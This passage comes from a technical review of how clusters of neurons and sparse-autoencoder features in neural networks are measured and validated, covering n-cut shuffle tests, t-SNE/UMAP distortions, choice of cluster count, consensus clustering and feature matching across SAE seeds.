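n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the links from cluster Xᵢ to neurons outside it. The volume vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of all the link weights of each neuron in the cluster. Each term is thus the share of a cluster's link weight that leaves it. The n-cut is 0 if no links join the clusters, and lower values mean better separation.

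If a partition ignores the wiring, a link from any cluster ends in cluster Xᵢ with probability vᵢ, Xᵢ's share of the total volume, so about 1 − vᵢ of Xᵢ's connections leave it. The n-cut is the sum of these fractions over all k clusters. Because the vᵢ add up to 1, the n-cut is about k − 1, or 3 for four clusters and 11 for twelve.

With k = 4, even random networks score below 3, because spectral clustering searches for a low cut and neurons connect only to neighbouring layers. Newly initialised networks had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, so a score of 2 is well below 3 but not far below the scores of random networks.

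### The 2020 results

The first version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), or animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). The final phase of training pruned each network by setting 90% of its weights to zero. The paper then compared the pruned network's n-cut for four clusters with those of 320 shuffled networks.

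All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, as were seven of the ten trained on MNIST and one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, raised the count to ten for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, while Fashion-MNIST stayed at ten.

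The differences were small. On MNIST without dropout, the average n-cut was 2.00 for trained networks and 2.04 for shuffled ones. Dividing n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's connections that leave it. That share was 50% in the trained networks and 51% in the shuffled ones. With dropout, the share in the trained networks was 46%. The paper describes the networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

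Part of the effect came from pruning. A pruned network differs from its shuffles in which connections survive and in how strong they are. To separate the two, the paper also shuffled only the non-zero weights, keeping the pattern of connections in place. On Fashion-MNIST with dropout, this pattern accounted for about three-quarters of the difference between the trained networks and the ordinary shuffles. Without dropout, none of the ten Fashion-MNIST networks beat all of these stricter shuffles, although all ten had beaten the ordinary ones.

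The appendix results may also be based on fewer shuffles than reported. With 320 shuffles, a p-value can be any multiple of 1/321. But the tables contain values such as 0.034, 0.065, 0.097 and 0.128, which are 11/321, 21/321, 31/321 and 41/321, and the others follow the same pattern. We would expect this if there were only 32 different shuffles and each was counted ten times. The smallest valid p-value would then be 1/33, or 0.03, instead of 0.003. The main results come from different shuffles, so they may not have this problem.

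Results were similar with seven or ten clusters, but with two, no network trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. This is probably because the best way to cut these networks in two is between layers. If weights have the same average size throughout, separating the inputs and first hidden layer from everything else gives an n-cut of 0.34, close to the trained networks' 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling weights within a layer does not change the total weight between two layers, so this cut has the same n-cut in a trained network and in its shuffles.

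### The 2021 results

In 2021, Filan and colleagues used twelve clusters and added convolutional networks (CNNs). They trained the MLPs and small CNNs on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and VGG, a larger CNN, on CIFAR-10. Besides dropout, they tried two penalties on large weights, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). They trained five networks for each combination of dataset and method, and compared most networks with 50 shuffles each. The table gives the number of networks that beat all 50 of their shuffles.

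| Training | Pruned | MLPs (of 10) | Small CNNs (of 10) | VGG (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | No | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Dropout | No | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| L1 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | No | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Dropout and L2 | No | – | – | 1 |
| No regulariser | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout | Yes | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| L1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout and L2 | Yes | – | – | 4 |

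The MLP results are clear without an L1 or L2 penalty. With the same recipe, no pruned small CNN passed. The L2 penalty had opposite effects in the two architectures. Before pruning, one of ten MLPs trained with it passed, compared with all ten small CNNs. VGG passed reliably only with both dropout and pruning, and pruning was not standard practice.

The failures under L1 are probably due more to the baseline than to the networks. Pruned L1 networks trained on MNIST had an average n-cut of 10.1, while shuffled versions of them averaged 2.7. L1 leaves few large weights, and in a trained network these may be concentrated on a few neurons. Shuffling scatters them over the whole layer, which can break the graph into small, nearly separate fragments with a very low n-cut. If so, a baseline that preserved each neuron's total connection strength would give a fairer comparison.

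A similar problem affected some networks trained with L2, whose n-cut was almost zero because a few neurons had become nearly disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, since they felt that the low values did not reflect the bulk of the network. Their concern about the score is reasonable, and retraining probably made passes rarer, because a near-zero n-cut would beat most shuffles. But the L2 results therefore describe networks selected by their n-cut. The paper mentions no such screening of the shuffles, and the p-value formula assumes that trained and shuffled networks are treated the same way.

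The team also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against 100 shuffles each. Five had a lower n-cut than all of their shuffles, and Inception-V3 had a lower n-cut than 99 of its shuffles. Two results show why a z-score does not measure the size of an effect. ResNet-34 had an n-cut of 6.318, while its shuffles averaged 6.375 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The difference is under 1% but equals 57 standard deviations. For ResNet-18, the difference was 7% but only about two standard deviations, because its shuffles varied much more.

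### Whether low cuts reflect separate functions

Filan and colleagues built "halves" datasets to test whether clusters arise when parts of a network compute different things. Each image consisted of two narrow MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images side by side. In the "same" version, both halves belonged to one class, which was the correct answer. In the "different" version, the classes of the two halves were independent, and the correct answer was the sum of the two class numbers modulo 10. A network could solve the "different" version by processing each half separately and combining the results, so they expected networks trained on this version to be more clusterable.

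All 20 MLPs trained on the "different" version had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, compared with 13 of 20 trained on the "same" version. The effect was large on MNIST after pruning, where the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for "different" and 0.11 below for "same". On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding differences were 0.41 and 0.35, and the "same" networks had the lower n-cut. The prediction therefore held relative to the shuffles but not in absolute terms. Because the comparison concerns only the n-cut, it does not establish that one cluster processed the left image and another the right.

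A version for CNNs put the two images in separate input channels. Before pruning, 4 of 10 networks beat their shuffles on the "different" task and none did on the "same" task. After pruning, none did on either task.

Two other experiments are evidence against a simple link between low n-cuts and separate functions. The first experiment combined MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. The n-cut was between the values for the two datasets alone. It should have been lower than both if different groups of neurons had specialised in digits and lines.

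In the second experiment, MLPs were trained on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, they could not learn the labels, and none of the 20 networks was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions. With 3,000 images and no dropout, they memorised every label, and all ten networks were more clusterable than every shuffled version, by a margin similar to that for real images. Filan and colleagues infer that clusterability comes with learning and not automatically from the training procedure. The experiment supports this, but random labels have no obvious subtasks to divide among groups of neurons, so a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions without having modules that a person could name.

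The n-cut can also change while the network's function stays the same. In networks that use the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the link weights in the graph but not the network's outputs. The team corrected for this when training networks to have low n-cuts, because training could otherwise lower the score by rescaling alone.

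### What changed between the two papers

The 2020 paper called its clusters modules and concluded that learning and pruning select for modularity. The 2021 paper mainly uses the term "clusterability" and distinguishes a low n-cut from one that is low compared with shuffled networks. It describes the results as "giving hope that networks are also in some sense modular". This wording fits the evidence better, since a shuffle test on weights does not measure what any cluster does. The experiments that removed clusters were moved to a separate paper.

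The claim about pruning also became narrower. Pruning had seemed to promote modularity in MLPs, but it did not help small CNNs cluster better than their shuffles under any of the training methods. The 2021 appendix repeats the earlier tables for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but leaves out the unfavourable result for CIFAR-10 MLPs, only one in ten of which had passed without dropout. Together, the papers show that some kinds of image classifier have more clustered weights than their shuffles. They don't show this for neural networks in general, and neither paper tested language models.

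### The "lobes" of a language model

Li and colleagues applied null comparisons to their roughly 16,000 SAE features from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two features as co-occurring if both had a coefficient above 1 somewhere in the same block. From these counts they computed the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, and used it for spectral clustering.

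With two clusters, one lobe was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split in two, with one part for short messages and dialogue and the other for long scientific papers. The clustering did not use the features' directions, so the team could test separately whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions.

In the first test, they clustered the features again by the cosine between their directions and computed the adjusted mutual information between the two partitions, which measures how well one partition predicts the other after a correction for chance. They then permuted the labels of the direction-based clusters as a null baseline, and the real score was 954 standard deviations above the permuted scores. In the second test, they trained a classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its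 direction and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

Li and colleagues conclude that "the lobes we see are real and not a statistical fluke". Both baselines remove every connection between co-occurrence and direction, so the results do show that features active in the same texts tend to point in similar directions. But a continuous gradient could produce the same pattern. Features might range gradually from code through technical writing to casual conversation, with their directions changing just as gradually. Cutting that gradient in two would produce "lobes" that match in both co-occurrence and direction.

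A small calculation shows how strong the match can be without any clusters. Take 16,000 points with two normally distributed coordinates that have a correlation of 0.8. The points form one smooth, elongated cloud. Let the first coordinate stand for co-occurrence and the second for direction, and cut each at its median. The two partitions agree on

1/2 + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 79.5%

of the points. If we permute one set of labels, the average agreement is 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. The real agreement is therefore about 75 standard deviations above chance, although the cloud has no gap anywhere.

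The same two partitions are about 4,200 standard deviations above chance when scored by mutual information. The scores differ so much because mutual information varies very little among permuted labels. A correlation of only 0.44 would reach 954 standard deviations. With four times as many points, the 75 would double and the 4,200 would quadruple. The example shows that a continuum could produce results as extreme as those reported, not that the lobes of Gemma-2-2b are a continuum.

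Li and colleagues use a more suitable baseline in another part of the same paper. They estimated the entropy of the cloud of feature directions, a measure of how spread out it is, from the distances between neighbouring points, and compared it with the entropy of a normal distribution with the same covariance. The normal distribution has the highest entropy possible for that covariance, so any clumping lowers the cloud's entropy below it. The true difference would be zero for the smooth cloud in the calculation above, whatever the correlation. The estimated difference was positive for the SAE features, and Li and colleagues describe their cloud as strongly clustered.

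This comparison handles the gradient problem better than the permuted labels do, but its evidence is weaker than it could be. The baseline entropy comes from a formula, while the entropy of the features is estimated in 100 dimensions, where methods based on neighbouring points can be inaccurate. Applying the same estimator to surrogate points drawn from the matched normal distribution would expose this error and provide a p-value. The paper is also inconsistent about the middle layers, where the main text describes the clustering as strongest but a figure caption describes the measure as reduced.

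Entropy also falls if the cloud has a smooth but non-normal shape, or if it contains many tiny groups of near-duplicate features. Li and colleagues leave open whether the differences between layers come from the lobes, from small geometric patterns among a few features, or from something else. A direct test of the lobes would need surrogate features whose directions and co-occurrence vary together smoothly and are as strongly associated as in the real SAE. If the real lobes had clearly fewer features near their boundary than lobes cut from these surrogates, that would be evidence of a gap between them.

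## Changing the algorithm, the similarity measure and the number of clusters

Since a shuffle test can support several partitions, researchers also use sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a partition depends on their choices. They repeat the clustering while varying one choice, such as the similarity measure, the algorithm or the number of clusters, and keep the network and the rest of the analysis fixed. They then score how well the partitions agree, usually with the ARI.

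*AlgoTrace* (2025), which clusters a language model's activations, varied the number of model responses in the data from 1 to 50 while keeping the layer (17) and the number of clusters (50) constant. Partitions based on five or more responses agreed closely. This check shows how much data the analysis needs, but it doesn't test the choice of layer or number of clusters. Changing one choice at a time also misses effects that appear only when two choices change together.

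Disagreement between two clusterings counts strongly against a claim that gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose a paper reports that a language model has a module for grammar. If the module disappears when the analyst asks for 55 clusters instead of 50, the claim is doubtful. But if it disappears when the analyst compares neurons by their weights instead of their activations, both clusterings may be correct, because neurons that are active together need not be strongly connected. The paper then has to make a narrower claim, for example that these neurons are active together on certain grammatical constructions.

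Agreement can also mislead. Two algorithms that both prefer compact groups may cut a smooth, elongated cloud in the same place.

### Upstream and downstream similarity

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared eight measures of similarity between neurons. They trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST and clustered each layer separately. Their upstream measures compare how two neurons respond to inputs, and their downstream measures compare how they affect the network's outputs or errors.

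Neurons with the same activations can have different outgoing weights. For example, two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases have the same activation on every image, but the next layer may add the first neuron's activation to the score for "3" and the second's to the score for "7".

| Measure | Type | Two neurons are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together across images |
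| Input sensitivity | Upstream | changes to the same pixels affect both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | changing either one shifts the ten outputs in the same pattern |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | the effect of one on the error depends on the activation of the other |

The covariance measure, for example, is

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₖ (hᵢ(xₖ) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(xₖ) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1),

where hᵢ(xₖ) is the activation of neuron i on image k, h̄ᵢ is its average and K is the number of images. All four measures use absolute values, so neurons with exactly opposite behaviour also count as similar. Each measure has a second version that divides Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which keeps a few highly variable neurons from dominating. For covariance, this gives the absolute correlation.

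Lange and colleagues grouped neurons into modules by treating the similarities between them as link weights and searching for the partition with the highest modularity Q. The search started from a spectral clustering and then repeatedly reassigned randomly chosen neurons. It could use up to 64 clusters but rarely used more than six. Untrained networks had about as many clusters as trained ones, so the number of clusters is not evidence of anything the networks learned.

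The team varied three regularisers: an L2 penalty on the weights (nine strengths), an L1 penalty (seven) and dropout (14 rates, from 5% to 70%). They trained nine networks for each of these 30 settings and discarded 21 whose test accuracy was below 80%, which left 249. They also analysed 500 untrained networks.

Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons, L2 to have little effect, L1 to raise modularity, and all the similarity measures to give consistent results. All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, while the number of clusters barely changed. The researchers conclude that dropout turns groups of neurons into near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can replace a neuron switched off during training. They suggest this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues'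 networks more clusterable. If so, some of those networks' low n-cuts reflect duplicated neurons rather than a division of labour.

The partitions were compared using Element Similarity, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when one partition predicts the other well. Other agreement scores gave qualitatively similar results. Each comparison used a single layer of a single network, so differences between the partitions came from the similarity measure, apart from some randomness in the search.

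The upstream measures usually agreed well with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with one another. Normalising the similarities made little difference on average. Lange and colleagues present the scores only as colours in a chart. Under weak regularisation, however, even the upstream measures agreed little with each other, and under a strong L1 penalty, the unnormalised downstream measures agreed moderately with the upstream ones.

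The downstream measures already agreed with each other in untrained networks, while the upstream measures came to agree only with training. Some of the downstream agreement probably comes from the formulas themselves. Output sensitivity is computed from JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of gradients of the outputs with respect to a layer's activations. Because a ReLU network's outputs are piecewise linear in those activations, the Hessian measure is computed from JᵀHJ, where H contains the second derivatives of the error with respect to the outputs. Both measures depend on J, so their agreement is only weak confirmation of either.

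The study predicts that the mismatch will hold more widely, but it covers only small networks on one simple task, MNIST, and it is unclear whether that task even has a modular solution. Still, the mismatch is a good reason to base a cluster's label on the similarity measure that produced the cluster. An upstream cluster supports a label such as "responds to curved strokes", and a downstream cluster supports one such as "raises the score for 3". Shilov and colleagues' influence scores for Llama's neurons multiply an activation by a gradient, so they combine upstream and downstream information.

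### Density-based clustering of SAE features

The choice of algorithm also matters. HDBSCAN extends DBSCAN so that it doesn't need a single fixed radius. It first measures the distance from each item to its m-th nearest neighbour; a short distance indicates a dense region. It then links the items into a tree, starting with the densest regions, and drops branches below a minimum size. Finally, it keeps the branches that persist over the widest range of densities and labels everything else as noise. If the user sets an optional distance ε, HDBSCAN does not split groups that are closer together than ε.

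Lim, Tantia and Sinem (2024) applied HDBSCAN to the decoder directions of SAE features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B in an informal blog post, *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*. Besides the algorithm, they had to choose a distance (based on the cosine), the minimum cluster size, the number of neighbours m and ε. Their comparison across layers used a minimum cluster size of 3, m = 3 and ε = 0.3.

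HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the features as noise in every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 Small, it put at most about 35% of features into clusters, and it reached that share in only one layer. With some settings, it also labelled more than 90% of the features in GPT-2 Small's last layer as noise. When a reader asked about other algorithms, the team replied that k-means and agglomerative clustering had given mixed results. They did not publish a systematic comparison of settings or algorithms, so it is unclear which clusters would still appear if either changed.

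The clusters the post describes are easy to interpret. One has 17 features for compass directions, and another has features for days of the week plus one for "Yesterday". A third has 11 features related to cooking, although a language model had described some of them individually as responding to punctuation or spatial relationships. But the post describes only about five, and their numbering implies that one layer alone has more than 1,000 clusters. Applying the same settings to random directions would show how many three-member clusters arise by chance.

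Some of these clusters may also reflect the SAE more than the language model. The compass cluster has four features for "north", and Lim and colleagues suggest that such clusters arise when an SAE splits one concept across several dictionary entries. A smaller dictionary might have one feature for "north" and no such cluster.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom grouped SAE features of the same two models by how often they are active together. They found clusters that map out interpretable subspaces, especially in small SAEs. This grouping and one based on direction can differ without either being wrong, because features that are active together need not point in similar directions.

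Two studies outside interpretability show how to check HDBSCAN's settings more thoroughly. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) clustered embeddings of language models' answers on 12 topics, using every combination of minimum cluster size from 3 to 100 and m from 1 to 10, for 11,760 runs in all. The median number of clusters never fell below 3.5, and ten of the topics always had at least three clusters. These results support the claim that most topics have more than two clusters, but they don't support any particular number.

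*Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, varied the minimum cluster size from 0.25% to 12% of the data and recorded the number of clusters and the share of points labelled as noise. The aim was to distinguish several lasting clusters from a single dense core that shrinks as the threshold changes. A minimum cluster size of 3 for Gemma-2-2B's roughly 16,000 features is only about 0.02% of the data. A setting this small may be right for finding near-duplicates, but it can break a continuum into many tiny groups. The brain study set a fairly large ε, 0.35 times the median distance between points, to prevent this.

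### How t-SNE and UMAP distort distances

Researchers often show clusters of features on a two-dimensional map, where the clusters can look like islands. Google PAIR, for example, used UMAP to draw 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and coloured them by hierarchical clustering. UMAP and the older method t-SNE are designed to keep each point near its neighbours in the original data, but they change larger distances.

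For each point i, t-SNE turns its distances d to the other points into neighbour probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²).

t-SNE sets σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then moves the points on the map until their similarities there, which are proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), match the original ones as closely as possible.

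This formula allows very different data to produce the same map. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both its numerator and denominator by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. For example, if points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 2 apart between them, the average silhouette is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette falls to about 0.015, but t-SNE draws the same map.

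Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that the strength of clusters in the data cannot be inferred from the map. For any clustered dataset, there is another with arbitrarily weak separation and the same set of possible t-SNE maps. They also proved that two datasets with almost identical distances between points can produce completely different maps. In one demonstration, changing the distances between 200 equidistant points by about 1% produced very different maps.

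This matters for SAE features because directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be almost equally far apart. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activation space, the cosine between two random directions is typically within 0.04 of zero. Some features are very similar to others, but the map may place the rest according to tiny differences in distance.

Real clusters can also disappear from the map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two separate normal distributions in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two groups. Adding a single point at the overall mean made the two groups disappear from the map, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most other points. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but it also produced similar islands for strongly and weakly separated data and was unstable when distances were nearly equal.

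Earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates clusters that are round and far enough apart, but an analyst who sees islands on a map also needs to know how often islands appear without such clusters. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) studied this in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* by working out where a new point would land on an existing map. If the point moves smoothly through the original space, its place on the map can suddenly jump. They found that one kind of jump exaggerates the separation between clusters and another creates small, false clusters in data without any. The false clusters tend to appear when the perplexity is too small.

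Density on the map is also unreliable. *InfoClus* (Lai, Heiter and colleagues, 2025) explains that t-SNE removes differences in density by using a separate σᵢ for each point. Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024) quotes similar warnings from UMAP's developers, who write that it is meant to put loose and dense regions "on an even footing" and can find structure in noise.

Clustering the map therefore adds a second source of error. *Unveiling Hidden Clustering* (2026), a study of radio bursts from space, projected its data onto a plane with UMAP and ran HDBSCAN on the result. A gap between two clusters could come from the bursts, from UMAP or from HDBSCAN's settings. Rerunning HDBSCAN on the same map cannot show which one caused it, and neither can a high silhouette score computed from distances on the map. It is safer to cluster the original vectors and use the map only for display.

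Lim and colleagues did cluster the features before drawing their maps, but the maps show only the features that HDBSCAN did not label as noise. Removing most of the points from sparse regions leaves gaps, so islands on these maps are poor evidence of separate groups among all features. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) also warn that UMAP maps of SAE features often distort neighbourhoods, and their tool focuses on selected concepts instead of a single map of all features.

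### The number of clusters as a resolution

Using more clusters gives a finer description, and more than one number of clusters can be right for the same data. Suppose 400 points form four tight groups of 100, arranged in two distant pairs. Two clusters and four clusters both follow real gaps in the data, while three clusters have to split one pair and leave the other whole.

The ARI between the two correct partitions is only 0.50, even though each of the four groups lies entirely inside one of the two pairs. A low ARI between partitions with different values of k therefore does not show that they conflict. The analyst should also check what share of each small cluster falls inside a single large one, and compare it with the share for random clusters of the same sizes. This check would be useful for the 10 and 20 modules reported for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It is uninformative for partitions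 cut from the same hierarchical tree, because those always nest.

*StructLens* (2026) found such a case when it clustered the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Both k = 2 and k = 3 gave sharp clusters with all but one of its similarity measures, and the partitions for a given k were consistent across text samples. These results support both resolutions as repeatable summaries, but they don't show that either model has two or three distinct stages, since layers that change gradually with depth can also split cleanly into consecutive blocks.

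Using too few clusters can hide a difference that matters. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used k-means to group the attention heads of two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. Heads that favoured particular amino acids and heads that attended to fixed positions tended to share a cluster with k = 2 but separated with k = 3. The paper chose k = 3 mainly because the variation within clusters fell only slowly beyond that point in both models. The silhouette score also peaked at 3 for ESM-3, but it behaved differently for ESM-C. The functional difference between the heads is a better argument for k = 3 than either measure.

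How k is chosen also limits what the result can show. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) tried five values of k from 4 to 12 and kept the one whose partition had the highest ARI with existing labels for the heads. This is a sensible way to pick candidates for further tests, but the highest ARI is biased upwards as a measure of agreement with those labels. A fair null baseline would select the best of the five values again for each permutation of the labels.

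Claims about clusters should state the number of clusters, k, and the range of k over which they hold. For each cluster, the analyst can find the best match at other values of k and measure the overlap as the number of shared members divided by the number of items in at least one of the two clusters. A paper could then report, for example, that a programming cluster keeps an overlap of at least 0.8 from k = 8 to k = 15 and splits beyond that. Some clusters may last over a wide range while others appear at only one value of k, so a single range for the whole partition can mislead. Repeatability can also vary with k. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means five times on GPT-2's token embeddings for each of several values of k, and the ARI between runs fell as k rose, though it stayed far above zero.

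### Consensus clustering

Consensus clustering combines many partitions into one. In the version that Monti and colleagues (2003) introduced in *Consensus Clustering*, the analyst repeatedly draws a random part of the data, often 80% of the items, and clusters it. For every pair of items, the consensus value is

Cᵢⱼ = (runs that put i and j together) / (runs that include both).

Values near 0 or 1 mean the runs agree about the pair. Clustering the matrix C then gives the consensus partition. To choose k, the analyst can compute the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC) for each candidate k and pick the one with the lowest PAC. PAC is the share of pairs with a value between, for example, 0.1 and 0.9.

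Consensus values measure stability, so even a smooth, elongated cloud can produce a matrix with two crisp blocks.

PAC also favours large k. If an algorithm ignores the data and assigns each item at random to one of k equally likely clusters, every pair's consensus value approaches 1/k over many runs. With k = 2 that value is 0.5, so every pair is ambiguous and PAC is 1. With k = 20 it is 0.05, so PAC is almost 0 and the random partitions appear to agree almost perfectly. Summaries of neural networks often use far more than 20 clusters.

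*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) reports this bias in simulated data with a single cluster. PAC fell steadily from k = 2 to k = 10, and the method chose k = 10. The paper's remedy is to run the full consensus procedure on many normally distributed surrogate datasets with the same correlations as the real data, and to calculate a p-value for every k.

They applied this test to seven published sets of disease subtypes. Two of the sets, one for lupus and one for breast cancer, showed no significant structure at any k, although the original studies had each reported seven subtypes. For lung cancer, both k = 2 (p = 0.0018) and k = 4 (p = 0.0032) were significant, which fits the idea that a dataset can have several valid resolutions.

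A significant result does not establish clusters, since a smooth cloud that is not normally distributed could also produce one. Testing nine values of k also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent, data without clusters would have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The tests are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but the analyst should still correct for the search over k.

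John and colleagues also compared their choices of k with the original ones by computing silhouette scores on t-SNE maps. Their choices scored higher in three of the four datasets where the two differed, but these scores depend partly on how t-SNE arranges the points.

The same procedure can combine partitions from different algorithms or similarity measures instead of different samples. This is reasonable if the alternatives are equally suitable for supporting the claim. But combining Lange and colleagues' upstream and downstream partitions would produce a compromise that might describe neither how the neurons respond nor what they affect.

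## Repeating the analysis with new seeds and data

Agreement between repeated runs is evidence only about the steps that changed between them. With a clustering of SAE features, an analyst can repeat four things:

| Repeated step | Held fixed | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering run, with a new seed | Data, SAE and network | The algorithm reaches the same solution from different starting points |
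| Data sample, with new text | SAE and network | The clusters do not depend on the particular text |
| SAE training, with a new seed | Network | The clusters are not products of one SAE |
| Network training, with a new seed | Architecture and training data | Training tends to produce these clusters in networks of this kind |

High agreement at one level does not guarantee high agreement at the others. K-means may return the same clusters in 100 runs on the features of one SAE, but could return different clusters for a new SAE. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) therefore repeats two stages of its method separately. It first retrains only the SAE, then keeps one SAE fixed and retrains only the component that selects features for each patient. It compares the results with random baselines.

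The claim determines which levels of repetition matter. A claim about Llama-3.1-8B concerns one particular network, so it does not have to hold for a retrained Llama, but it must hold for a retrained SAE, because the SAE is only an instrument for studying that network. Clusters of neurons avoid this requirement because they don't depend on an SAE.

Claims about networks in general need to be tested on new networks. A new or altered network also needs a new SAE, so a change in the features could come from either the network or the SAE. For networks that change during further training, *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* retrains the SAE on the unchanged network and uses the resulting drift as a baseline. Even neurons may lack exact counterparts in another network. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, cites earlier work that matched the neurons of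 two networks by the correlation of their activations. Some neurons had a single partner, while others corresponded only as groups that spanned the same subspace.

### Stability of a single cluster

The ARI scores a whole partition, so a few reliable clusters can go unnoticed among many unreliable ones. In 2007, Hennig proposed a bootstrap check that scores each cluster separately. The analyst draws n items at random with replacement from the original n, which leaves out about 37% of them, and clusters the sample. The analyst then limits each original cluster to the sampled items and finds the new cluster with the largest Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by items in at least one of the two clusters). Each original cluster's score is its average overlap across, for example, 100 samples. By a common rule of thumb, a cluster is stable if it scores 0.75 or more and should not be trusted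 if it scores below 0.6.

The score depends on cluster size. Swapping 100 members of a 700-neuron cluster for outsiders lowers the overlap to 0.75, but in the six-neuron cluster for "an", a single swap lowers it to 5/7, or 0.71. Very large clusters can overlap substantially by chance. If both partitions split the items into equal halves, the best overlap is at least 1/3. Each cluster therefore needs its own null baseline, such as the score of clusters of the same size in shuffled data.

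When clustering neurons or features, it makes more sense to resample the text than the neurons or features themselves. The analyst already has every neuron in the network, but could easily have used different text to compute their similarities. Each round draws whole documents, because tokens within a document depend on each other, and then recomputes the similarities and the clusters. A cluster that reappears across rounds may still have no gap separating it from its neighbors. For example, a clustering algorithm may split an elongated cloud of points into the same two halves every time.

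### Why feature clusters inherit the instability of features

Resampling the text leaves an SAE's features unchanged, but retraining the SAE replaces them, so a cluster from the original SAE cannot reappear with the same members.

Suppose that 30% of the features in each of two SAEs have a counterpart in the other. In a cluster of 100 features from the first SAE, about 30 will have a counterpart. Even if all 30 counterparts fall in one cluster of 100 in the second SAE, the overlap is only 30/170, or 0.18. If 64% of the features have counterparts, the highest possible overlap between two such clusters is 0.47, which still fails the rule of thumb.

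An analyst could instead compute the ARI on the matched features alone. In this example the score could be a perfect 1, although the comparison ignores 70% of the features. A paper that uses this score should also report the share of features it covers. The unmatched features can also affect how the matched ones are clustered, since spectral clustering computes each item's coordinates from the whole graph.

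### Matching features between runs

Like clusters, features have no fixed numbering across runs, so researchers usually match them by the cosine between their decoder directions, in one of two ways.

**Nearest-cosine matching** pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other SAE, so several features can share a partner. **One-to-one matching** gives every feature its own partner and chooses the pairs that maximize the sum of their cosines. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every combination.

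Suppose features a₁ and a₂ have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature b₁ of the other SAE, and 0.1 and 0.3 with b₂. Nearest-cosine matching pairs both with b₁, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, for an average of 0.6. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, both features count as matched under nearest-cosine matching, but only a₁ does under one-to-one matching.

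In practice the two methods agree closely. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of matched features had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978. The choice of summary score matters more. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compute one matching from the decoder directions and another from the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use the average over all one-to-one pairs:

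MCC = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

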